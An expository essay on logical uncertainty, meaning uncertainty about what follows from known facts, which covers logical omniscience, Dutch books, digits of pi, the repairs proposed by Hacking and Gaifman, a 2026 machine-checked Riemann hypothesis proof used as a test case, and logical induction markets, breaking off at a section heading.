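# Logical uncertainty: knowing the facts that fix a system's behaviour without knowing the behaviour

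## Knowing how a machine works without knowing what it will do

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts that a reasoner already has. Someone who has read every line of a computer program, but has not run it, may not know what it will print. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the whole board may not know whether White can force a win. In both cases the answer follows from what the person knows, but they have not worked it out. Uncertainty about which side of a coin is up under a cup is different, because someone has to look at the coin to find out.

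The subject lies between logic and probability theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Bernoulli, who laid the foundations of statistics, and George Boole, who wanted to unify logic with probability. By 1950, the statistician I. J. Good had recognised that ordinary probability theory does not allow for this sort of uncertainty. Much of the recent work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies the theory of advanced AI. Many of these researchers discuss their work on the forum LessWrong, whose reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* defines the subject more briefly as "uncertainty about computations".

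### The black box

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an imaginary black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated chain of ramps and levers that carries a ball from the input chute to one of the output chutes. Their 2015 report on logical uncertainty opens with the same box. The report's abstract, which appears in MIRI's January 2015 announcement *New report*, gives a software example in which a reasoner knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs.

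Suppose a visitor who has never seen inside the box and an engineer who has its complete blueprints both have to guess where the ball will come out. The visitor doesn't know which machine the box contains. This is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about which facts hold, and thinking alone cannot remove it. (Soares and Fallenstein call it "environmental uncertainty" in their 2015 report.) The engineer's uncertainty is logical, because she knows exactly which machine is inside but has not traced the ball through its hundreds of parts. Both might give odds of fifty-fifty.

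A reader of the 2015 report asked Soares what it means to know how the machine works if one cannot say what it does. Soares answered that such a person understands the machine's construction and physics well enough to write a computer program that outputs 0 if the ball takes one chute and 1 if it takes the other. A person can write that program without knowing which digit it will output.

The engineer, like the visitor, could settle the matter by dropping a ball in and watching. That would not make her earlier uncertainty empirical, because observation can remove either kind. Uncertainty is logical if enough thinking, with no new observation, would also have removed it.

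*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. The reasoner knows the algorithm but can still be unsure of the output in two ways. A coin toss that the reasoner did not see may determine the input, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, which the reasoner has not had time to work out. Learning about the coin requires looking at it, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising one's beliefs. With the digit, reasoning in isolation "can and should" change one's beliefs. The example improves on the black box in that both kinds of uncertainty concern a single machine that the reasoner fully understands, so the difference between them cannot be ignorance of how the machine works.

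Another reader doubted the distinction and asked why a contraption inside a box should count as "logical" and the cards in another player's hand as "environmental". Soares replied that poker involves both kinds of uncertainty. Not knowing which cards the opponent has is environmental uncertainty, while not knowing which hands the opponent can make from those cards, despite knowing the rules, would be logical uncertainty.

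In the last betting round of Texas hold'em, a player sees her own two cards and five shared ones, which leaves 45 cards unseen and 990 possible pairs in her opponent's hand. She can't work out which pair it is just by thinking. Once she sees the pair, the rules determine which of the opponent's 21 possible five-card hands is best or tied for best. But a beginner may see all seven cards and still not notice that they contain a straight.

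The most common real cases involve software. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026), which develops a formal system for reasoning about programs under uncertainty, starts with someone who has investigated two programs and formed tentative beliefs about each. There is a fact about how each program behaves, but the usual ways of checking make people more confident without making them certain, so probabilities describe their beliefs best. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point using game theory. Some software agents decide whether to cooperate by searching for a proof about the other agent's code. Such a search either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available.

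### Facts, rule and behaviour

All of these examples fit one notation. Let $L$ stand for the low-level facts about a system, $f$ for a known rule that takes those facts to a result, and $Y$ for the system's behaviour, so that

$$Y = f(L).$$

For the two-wire computer, $L$ is the program and its input, and $f$ runs a program on an input. For the black box, $L$ is the machine's blueprint and the ball's position, and $f$ is ordinary mechanics. The visitor's ignorance of the machine is then ignorance of $L$, and the visitor can know the rule $f$ throughout.

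A reasoner with empirical uncertainty does not know $L$ and has to spread probability over the states $\ell$ that it might be. The rule carries that spread over to behaviour:

$$P(Y = y) = \sum_{\ell \,:\, f(\ell) = y} P(\ell).$$

The probability of a result is the total probability of all the states that would lead to it. Statistical uncertainty is the case where the reasoner has a summary of the system but never observed its detailed state. Physicists call the full detailed state, such as the position and momentum of every particle in a gas, a microstate. A macrostate is a summary, such as a temperature and a pressure, that very many microstates share. A high-level model is a simpler description of a system that keeps only some of its features but still answers some questions about it.

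In pure logical uncertainty, the reasoner knows $L$ and $f$ but has not computed $f(L)$. The formula doesn't help here. All the probability is on one state, so the sum assigns probability 1 to one result and 0 to all the others, but the reasoner can't tell which result gets the 1.

Using the formula also requires evaluating $f$ over and over, because to add up the states that lead to $y$, one has to know where each state leads. A person who could always do this would have only empirical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such a person, Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game it is, but for any deterministic game he knows which button presses produce which pictures on the screen. His counterpart, Emmy, lives inside the world she is reasoning about and is much smaller than it. Someone in her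 position might even know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe, but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. She would be certain of $L$ and unsure of almost everything about $Y$.

Real people lack some of the facts and have not worked out everything that follows from the facts they do have. Soares and Fallenstein, citing the logician Haim Gaifman, hold that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. It comes up whenever someone considers the consequences of a plan or what an observation implies.

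The mixture matters because a gap in someone's reasoning can distort their view of the facts. Testing a hypothesis with Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and working that out requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who does not know what a belief implies cannot know how much a successful prediction supports it.

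The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* recounts a well-known example from the history of physics. In 1915 Einstein had a new theory of gravity, general relativity. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun advances at an anomalous rate. Einstein derived the anomaly from his theory and found that Newton's theory did not entail it, so he rightly became more confident in his own. Which theory of gravity is true is an empirical question, but Einstein's confidence changed because he had finished a calculation, without any new observation. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, because the textbook rule for changing one's beliefs permits a change only when new evidence arrives.

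### The last digit of a power of seven

An example small enough to do by hand shows both sorts of uncertainty with the same numbers. Let $f(x)$ be the last digit of $7^x$. The first five powers of seven are 7, 49, 343, 2401 and 16,807, so the last digits are 7, 9, 3, 1 and then 7 again. These four digits repeat forever, because the last digit of each power depends only on the last digit of the one before.

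Suppose somebody secretly draws $x$ at random from the numbers 1 to 4. Each value of $x$ gives a different last digit of $7^x$, so 7, 9, 3 and 1 each have probability 1/4. A reasoner who knows everything about powers of seven cannot predict the digit any better.

Now suppose that $x$ is 1,000,003 and the reasoner knows it. The number $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$ has more than 845,000 digits, far too many to multiply out by hand. A reasoner who has not noticed the cycle may see only that a power of seven is never divisible by 2 or by 5, which leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9 as possible last digits. With no reason to prefer any of them, this reasoner may also give each a probability of 1/4. But another minute's thought is enough to work out that the number ends in 3, because dividing 1,000,003 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3 and the third digit in the cycle is 3.

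The probability can move in steps as the reasoning advances, although $x$ was known from the beginning:

| What the reasoner has worked out so far | Last digits still open | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all ten | 1/10 |
| No power of 7 is divisible by 2 or 5 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1/4 |
| $x$ is odd, so $7^x$ is 7 times a power of 49, and powers of 49 end in 9 or 1 | 3, 7 | 1/2 |
| The last digits repeat every four powers, and $x$ leaves remainder 3 | 3 | 1 |

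The secret draw can produce some of the same probabilities. If the person who drew $x$ reveals that it is odd, the probabilities of 7 and 3 each rise to 1/2. That update required new information from outside, and the next one will too.

The probabilities of a quarter also need different justifications in the two cases. If the draw is repeated many times, the digit will be 7 in about a quarter of the cases. Repeating the calculation of $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$ gives no such frequency, because the last digit is always 3. A forum post, *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, asks what could justify the quarters here, using the example of a robot that has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime number and wins a cookie if it is right. The robot can't calculate the answer in that time, but a guess is still better than silence. The problem is to explain why it should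 consider 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally likely when three of the four are mathematically impossible.

The post proposes proving what one can in the time available, then spreading the remaining probability as evenly as the proven results allow. Suppose that exactly one of three statements A, B and C is true, but the robot has to discover this piece by piece, by deduction alone. Before it has proved anything, it gives A a probability of 1/2. There are eight ways for the three statements to be true or false, and proving that at least one statement is true rules out one of them. A is true in four of the remaining seven, so its probability becomes 4/7. A proof that A and B cannot both be true lowers it to 2/5, and a proof that A and C cannot both be true lowers it to 1/4. Finally, the robot proves that B and C cannot both be true, which raises the probability of A to 1/3 even though the result does not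 mention A.

This gives a reasoner with little time usable numbers, which improve as it proves more. The starting point is strange, though, because a robot that has proved nothing gives 1/2 to every digit, including 2. The even spread is a choice about how to treat ignorance, and nothing in arithmetic makes it correct.

Information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits, treats the two versions of the example very differently. Write $H$ for entropy, the standard measure. When $x$ is a secret draw from four equally likely values, $H(L)$ is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, and $H(Y)$ is 2 bits as well. A basic theorem of the subject is that a deterministic rule cannot add entropy:

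$$H(f(L)) \le H(L).$$

If the reasoner knows $x$, then $H(L)$ and $H(Y)$ must both be zero, even if the reasoner cannot choose between four digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces results like this to a hidden assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. The paper limits the observer's computing time instead, and under such a limit a deterministic process can create information. Its simplest example is a cryptographic random number generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string of digits. An observer with limited time finds the string as unpredictable as a series of coin tosses, while one with unlimited time learns nothing from it beyond what the seed and the program already contained.

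### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory makes the same assumption, called logical omniscience, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. This follows from the requirement that probabilities be consistent with one another, although no axiom states it.

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace it to two principles that both follow from the axioms. A reasoner's credence in $A$, written $\mathrm{Cr}(A)$, is how confident the reasoner is in $A$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

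- If $A$ logically entails $B$, then $\mathrm{Cr}(A) \le \mathrm{Cr}(B)$. Someone who is 80% confident that it is raining has to be at least 80% confident that it is raining or snowing.
- If $T$ is a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible case, then $\mathrm{Cr}(T) = 1$.

The entailment principle is enough to show what happens to a reasoner who knows $L$ and $f$. Let $K$ be the statement that the facts are $L$ and the rule is $f$, and let $y^*$ be the actual value of $f(L)$. The reasoner is certain of $K$, so $\mathrm{Cr}(K) = 1$. Since $K$ entails that $Y = y^*$,

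$$1 = \mathrm{Cr}(K) \le \mathrm{Cr}(Y = y^*) \le 1.$$

The credence in $y^*$ is therefore exactly 1, and every other result gets 0. The argument holds whether the calculation from $L$ to $y^*$ takes a minute or the lifetime of the universe. An ideal Bayesian who knows the rules of arithmetic and knows that $x$ is 1,000,003 is certain that the last digit is 3, and the engineer's fifty-fifty credence about the black box violates the probability axioms. The same reasoning rules out uncertainty about any digit of π.

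One could answer that the engineer is making a mistake, though a forgivable one. The usual argument for the axioms supports this. It uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Somebody who gives 1/4 to each possible last digit of $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$ should be willing to pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, even though that ticket can never pay. The same ticket is a fair bet in the case of the secret draw, since $x$ might be 1.

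But the bookmaker in this story has done a calculation that the customer has not. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, consider the standard implausibly strong because a bookmaker can win by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. A person would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bet. So the argument shows only that an omniscient reasoner would not say 1/4. It leaves open what the engineer should say before she has traced the ball.

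The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects other replies from defenders of the standard theory. One is that an ideal can be worth striving for even if nobody reaches it. Another is that sciences often begin with an idealised model and remove the idealisations one at a time. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps the robot that has only ten seconds.

The obvious fix is to let the reasoner consider logically impossible worlds. In Soares and Fallenstein's machine example, the engineer would give some probability to the world in which the ball goes where the mechanism sends it, and some to a world in which the same mechanism sends it down the other chute. The second world is logically impossible, but she does not know which of the two is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein saw two open questions here: what exactly an impossible possibility is, and how much probability each should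 get at the start.

Skipper and Bjerring argue that the repair tends to fail in one of two ways. If the impossible worlds must still obey some weaker logic, the reasoner is omniscient about that logic, which no human is either. If they need not obey any logic, the reasoner need not be competent at anything, and could be more confident that it is raining than that it is raining or snowing. Skipper and Bjerring instead model what an agent can infer with limited cognitive resources. In the powers-of-seven example, this would distinguish between two people who both fall short of the ideal. One assigns probability 1/4 to each of the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. The other assigns 9/10 to 3 and 9/10 to 7, although it takes no calculation to see that a number has only one last digit.

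## A digit of pi that nobody has worked out

To be certain where the ball will go, the ideal reasoner of standard probability theory has to know the blueprint of the machine. Certainty about a digit of π takes much less. Garrabrant and colleagues let $\varphi$ stand for the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The digits of π follow from its definition by arithmetic, so if $\varphi$ is true, it is a theorem. A theorem follows from any statement at all, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever implies it:

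$$\Pr(1+1=2) \le \Pr(\varphi).$$

A coherent reasoner, meaning one whose probabilities obey the axioms, must therefore be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same steps applied to "not $\varphi$" give $\varphi$ probability 0. Most people would say 1/10, which the axioms rule out in both cases.

This digit is easy to look up. Daniel Shanks and John Wrench computed the first 100,265 digits in 1961, and the record is now more than 300 trillion. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention the $10^{100}$th digit, which nobody has worked out and no existing computer could come close to reaching. The axioms still require certainty about both digits.

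The derivation depends on how broadly we define "follows from". In *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, Hosni and Landes (2023) set out a simple version of the theory that starts from a finite list of basic sentences. A valuation marks each basic sentence as true or false, and fixed rules determine whether compound sentences are true. For example, "A and B" is true when both A and B are true. B is a consequence of A if every valuation that makes A true also makes B true.

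Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" are two basic sentences on the list. Some valuation makes the first true and the second false, so the second doesn't follow from the first, and a reasoner can give it a probability of 1/10 without breaking any rule. The reasoner must recognise every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't need to know any arithmetic, so it may also give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 1/10. A logic that can prove simple sums would rule that out, but it would also prove what the 87,653rd digit is.

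### Good, Savage and the cost of thinking

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good describes probability as the logic of degrees of belief and of "their possible modification in the light of experience". Beliefs about π do not fit this description well, because a calculation can change them without any new experience. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good with recognising the problem and making an early proposal to weaken coherence so that a limited reasoner could satisfy it.

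The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built one of the standard theories of personal probability, used a digit of π to illustrate a problem with his theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing that digit, even if computing it costs more than they could win.

Suppose a ticket costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if some remote digit of pi is a 7. At a probability of 1/10 the ticket is worth 10 cents, so buying it without computing the digit gains 5 cents on average. A person who computes the digit first will buy only if it is a 7, which gains 95 cents one time in ten, or 9.5 cents on average. The computation is worth the difference, 4.5 cents. If computer time costs more than that, it is better to buy the ticket without computing the digit.

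This advice is sensible, and it also follows from the standard theory if someone has drawn the digit at random and hidden it in a drawer. Opening the drawer is then worth up to 4.5 cents. The advice doesn't follow for a digit of π, because the calculation uses a probability of 1/10, which the theory doesn't allow in that case. Under the theory, the reasoner already knows the digit, so computing it is worth nothing. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

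### What the repairs give up

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person at a given time, which is anything the person does not yet know to be false. Someone who knows A and knows that A implies B may not yet have inferred B, so for that person B could still be false. Before anyone calculates the digit, all ten values are possible in this sense and can share the probability, until the finished calculation rules out nine of them.

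The cost is that the rules now constrain people much less. Two statements that are logically equivalent can have different probabilities until somebody notices the equivalence. Someone could also give 97% to the digit being a 9, for no reason, without breaking any rule. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to Hacking's approach and others like it. Such proposals suspend the rule about consequences until someone has proved the implication, but they don't settle what the probabilities should be in the meantime. A reasoner who was almost sure that the $10^{100}$th digit is a 9, with no grounds for it, would look unreliable. They trace back to Savage the idea that such a reasoner should go by how often similar claims are true, which gives about 10% for each digit. (Logical inductors, which the next section describes, learn this figure.)

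Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) instead restricts the set of sentences that a reasoner with limited means considers, and requires probabilities to be coherent only within that set. For the digit, the set might be the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", along with the knowledge that exactly one of them is true. A probability of 1/10 for each is coherent. As the reasoner adds the intermediate steps of the calculation to the set, more and more probability assignments become incoherent, until only 0 and 1 are left. On this approach, the probability a reasoner should give each value of the digit depends on which sentences it can consider and which inferences it can make.

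A third approach is to admit impossible worlds, as in the black-box example. For the digit there would be ten worlds, nine of them impossible. Philosophers would call each one an epistemic possibility, meaning it is compatible with what the person has worked out so far. According to Hosni and Landes, Jeff Paris showed that de Finetti's betting argument for probability does not require classical logic and that many other logics have their own versions of coherence. Roughly, a person is coherent if no set of bets loses in every world that the chosen logic allows. Adding the nine impossible worlds makes a probability of 1/10 coherent, because each ticket then pays in one of the ten worlds.

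These worlds are hard to describe, though. If the digit is really a 7, a world where it is a 4 must also contain a wrong sum somewhere in the calculation. In classical logic a single contradiction implies everything, so the worlds can justify the 1/10 only if the reasoner does not follow the consequences of the 4 very far. Skipper and Bjerring's objection, that such worlds obey either too much logic or too little, applies here.

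### The case for treating the digit as an ordinary unknown

One could reply that these repairs are unnecessary because uncertainty about the digit is just like any other uncertainty. The digit is already settled, but so are many things that people bet on. The mathematician Émile Borel pointed out that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about a coin after the toss and before anyone looks. Hosni and Landes repeat his example and suggest using "uncertainty" for the state of mind of anyone who does not know whether an event is true, whatever the reason.

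The digit also lacks a frequency, as the last digit of $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$ did, but this is common too. Hosni and Landes use "singular events" for events that can happen only once, such as the outcome of one's own wedding. People forecast such events all the time, and the betting approach to probability works for these events without a long run of repetitions.

Learning works the same way as well. Suppose a friend looks up the digit and reads out "seven". The friend misreads one digit in a hundred, and all nine wrong digits are equally likely. Starting from 1/10 for each digit, Bayes' theorem gives

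$$\Pr(7 \mid \text{“seven”}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{900}} = 0.99.$$

The calculation would be the same if the friend had read the digit off a card drawn at random. But the formula uses the probability that the friend would say "seven" if the digit were a 4, and for a digit of π that case may be mathematically impossible. A strictly standard reasoner would not need such a probability, although ordinary people use one whenever they weigh up a report about mathematics.

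The remaining argument for a difference in kind is the Dutch book. The customer in the previous section bought a ticket that could never pay. But a bookmaker who has secretly looked inside a box can also take money from a customer who hasn't, and that customer is ignorant in the most ordinary way. Comparing bets with identical prices helps show whether the two losses differ.

Somebody draws a three-digit number at random and seals it in an envelope. A customer has counted the possibilities and knows that the digits add up to a multiple of 9 with probability 1/9, and that the number is divisible by 3 with probability 1/3. He does not realise that the first guarantees the second, so he treats them as independent and gives 1/27 to both being true. That figure looks fine by itself, because the general limits that Hosni and Landes quote from Boole and Maurice Fréchet allow the probability of both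 to lie anywhere from 0 to 1/9.

The customer will then sell a bookmaker these two tickets at what he considers fair prices:

- One pays a dollar if the digits do not add up to a multiple of 9, and costs 8/9 of a dollar.
- The other pays a dollar if the digits do add up to a multiple of 9 and the number is divisible by 3, and costs 1/27 of a dollar.

The bookmaker pays about 92.6 cents for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so the customer loses about 7.4 cents whatever number is in the envelope.

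Now suppose that the bets are about dinner guests. The customer thinks that Anna will come with probability 1/9 and Ben with probability 1/3, independently of each other. The bookmaker has heard that Anna never goes anywhere without Ben. He buys two tickets from the customer at the same prices as before, one that pays if Anna stays away and another that pays if they both come. The customer again loses 7.4 cents, whoever turns up. But few people would call the customer irrational, since he just didn't know that Anna only goes out with Ben.

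A defender of the standard theory can correctly answer that Anna might have come alone, in which case neither ticket would have paid and the customer would have kept all 92.6 cents. No number in the envelope could have had the same result. A Dutch book, strictly defined, requires a loss in every logically possible case, so only the bets on the envelope qualify. But the customer can't use this distinction when he sets his prices, because nothing he has worked out so far rules out a number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 but which isn't divisible by 3.

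The first customer could have avoided his loss by spending a few minutes with a pencil, discovering the link between the digits and the number 3, and raising his price, whereas the second could have thought all evening without learning anything about Anna's habits. So the Dutch book does reveal a fault in the first customer's prices, one he could have corrected by thinking. Whether he should have done so is Savage's question of whether thinking is worth the time it takes, and for a digit that takes centuries to compute, it plainly isn't.

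Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane take up the dispute in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They work in the tradition of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a person's probabilities as prices at which the person would buy or sell bets. Prices are coherent if they allow no Dutch book. Unlike a bet on a coin, a bet on a digit of π has the same outcome in every state of the world, so only one price for it is coherent, and somebody who has not done the calculation usually can't tell which.

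Seidenfeld and his co-authors regard the earlier repairs as changes to this theory's requirements. In a 1971 paper, Good dropped the requirement that people use all of their evidence. A person could, for example, ignore the fact that a digit belongs to π and treat it as an entry in a table of random digits. Gaifman relaxed the requirement about which sentences must have probabilities, and Hacking's version did both. Seidenfeld and his co-authors keep the theory as it is and conclude that uncertainty about mathematics can be modelled as incoherence, as long as incoherence comes in degrees.

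A person's incoherence can be measured by how much they can be made to lose for certain, relative to the size of the bets. If size means the amount that the tickets pay out, a person who gives probability $p$ to the true digit, and divides the rest among the other nine, can be made to lose at most $1-p$ dollars per dollar of tickets. When $p$ is 1/10, this rate is 0.9. Partial progress that raises $p$ to 1/2 lowers the rate to 0.5, and finishing the calculation lowers it to 0. A limited reasoner can therefore try to lower the rate, but only someone who knows the true digit can calculate it.

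They also outline how such a reasoner could use Monte Carlo methods, which answer questions by random sampling. A standard test for large primes applies this approach to a purely mathematical question. Each round picks a random number and does a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes, while a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time. The chance that such a number passes twenty rounds is below one in a trillion. Although whether the number is prime isn't random, the evidence comes from random draws, so ordinary statistics can describe how strong it is.

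On this account, uncertainty about the digit differs from uncertainty about the coin because a person can be unsure of a coin and remain perfectly coherent, but mathematics does not require a second sort of probability. That seems about right for betting and learning. The stronger reason for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is practical, since only someone who has not finished reasoning can make progress just by thinking for longer.

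### Could thinking alone settle it?

Uncertainty is logical if enough thinking would remove it, even if observation removes it first, as usually happens with hard mathematical questions. Shanks and Wrench, for example, learned their 100,265 digits of pi by reading a computer's printout.

Soares gave a good test case when he answered readers of his and Fallenstein's 2015 report. He asked them to imagine a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is under $10^{100}$ symbols long. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The program would be short and easy to understand, but nobody knew whether it would report "proof found" or "no proof found".

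The answer is now known. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Even at a thousand symbols per line, it would have about 17 billion symbols, far fewer than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). If Soares's program searches through proofs in Lean, or in another system at least as strong, it would output "proof found".

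Nobody could have learned this by running the program. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with only about 76,000 lines. Even if each line had just ten characters and the alphabet had just two, a search through all possible texts in order of length would have to go past more than $10^{228{,}000}$ of them to reach this one. Mathematicians know what the program would print because they proved by a completely different method that such a text exists.

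They did not learn it by thinking in isolation either. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certificate rests mostly on observations of computers. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the exported file.

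Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. He later checked the shorter version, which six checkers accepted in a five-hour run.

Repeating the checks makes sense only because part of the doubt was empirical. A checker might contain a bug, or malicious code in the proof might tamper with it. Programs written separately are unlikely to fail in the same way on the same proof, so each agreement is further evidence. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. That answers doubts about the logic, but whether a particular computer ran the checker properly is still an empirical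 question.

Understanding of the proof lags well behind its verification. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks do not explain the proof and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expected that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

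Most people heard of the proof from reports such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). A reader who believes the headline has removed a logical uncertainty by observing a web page. Any doubt she has about the journalist is empirical, and thinking about prime numbers won't remove it. But she could also, at least in principle, settle the hypothesis itself by working through the proof, an option she doesn't have with a tossed coin.

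The line between thinking and observing is not always clear. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper has to look at the page to read the result, and a pocket calculator differs from the paper mainly in doing more of the multiplication. It is more useful to ask what the new information rules out. Looking at the coin rules out a case that was possible given everything the person knew, whereas learning the product rules out only cases that were impossible from the start, whether the person learns it from a calculator, a friend or a newspaper.

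"Could" also has to mean "could with unlimited time and memory", since no human being will ever think through to the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Even unlimited deduction can leave someone uncertain about a system whose rules they know completely. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stop only if it finds one. Its rules fix whether it will ever stop. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, nobody can prove this from those same axioms. Watching the program can't show that it runs forever either, because it might still stop later.

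Soares's program avoids this difficulty because its search has a limit of a googol symbols and so must eventually end. Digits of π avoid it for a similar reason, since methods for computing them reach any given digit after a finite number of steps. The only obstacle for a reasoner is the time those steps take.

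## A program too slow to run, and how logical induction predicts it

Suppose a program called prg takes a whole number as input and prints 0, 1 or 2. Anyone can read the code, but each input takes ten times as long to run as the one before. Input 1 takes a day, so input 8 takes ten million days, or about 27,000 years. Someone who has to bet this week on the output for input 8 is logically uncertain about it, and standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, just as it doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of π.

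*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, uses a program of this kind to test forecasting methods. The axioms of arithmetic do not prove that their program, prg, only ever prints 0, 1 or 2, although running it on any one input proves the claim for that input. Logical induction is meant to predict each result before the run finishes, by finding patterns in earlier results. *Math for AI safety* presents it as one answer for software agents that have to act before their search for a proof has finished.

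### A market in sentences

The method treats each sentence of a formal language as a share worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for every sentence $\varphi$ and has to buy and sell at that price. A price of 40 cents for "prg(8) = 2" means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 40%.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine the reasoner filling in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column every day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner has already concluded from what it could conclude with more work. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but if they see a sum of seventeen ones written out, they have to count the ones before they can say whether it is even.

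Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that has output a finite set of sentences $D_n$ by day $n$ and never retracts any. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with proofs of at most $n$ characters. For prg, the process might output "prg(3) = 1" when the third run ends.

Until then, someone who holds shares in "prg(3) = 1" cannot be sure what they are worth. A *world* is any way of marking every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, since they can contain wrong sums that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. This causes less trouble here than in the earlier theories, because worlds are used only to value each share at \$1 or nothing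 and so work out what a portfolio is worth.

### What it takes to exploit the market

A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling based on the prices up to and including today's. The theory covers only efficiently computable traders, meaning that a program can work out the strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

If a trader buys $s_i(\varphi)$ shares of $\varphi$ on day $i$, with a negative number for a sale, its net worth on day $n$ in a world $W$ is

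$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\varphi} s_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi) - \mathbb{P}_i(\varphi)\bigr),$$

where $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in $W$ and 0 if it is false. The trader *exploits* the market if the values of $V_n(W)$, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is some fixed sum, say \$20, that the trader can never lose more than, while its possible gains eventually pass any figure one cares to name.

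Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 30, the trader has risked at most \$15, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day without risk. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for \$5, and the deductive process then outputs "A or B". The portfolio is now worth at least \$10 in every world that is still plausible, even if the axioms settle neither A nor B.

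A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*. The criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. The customer who lost 7.4 cents on the number in the envelope can still meet it, unless they repeat the mistake every day in a way that a fast program could detect.

### Selling sevens at 50 cents

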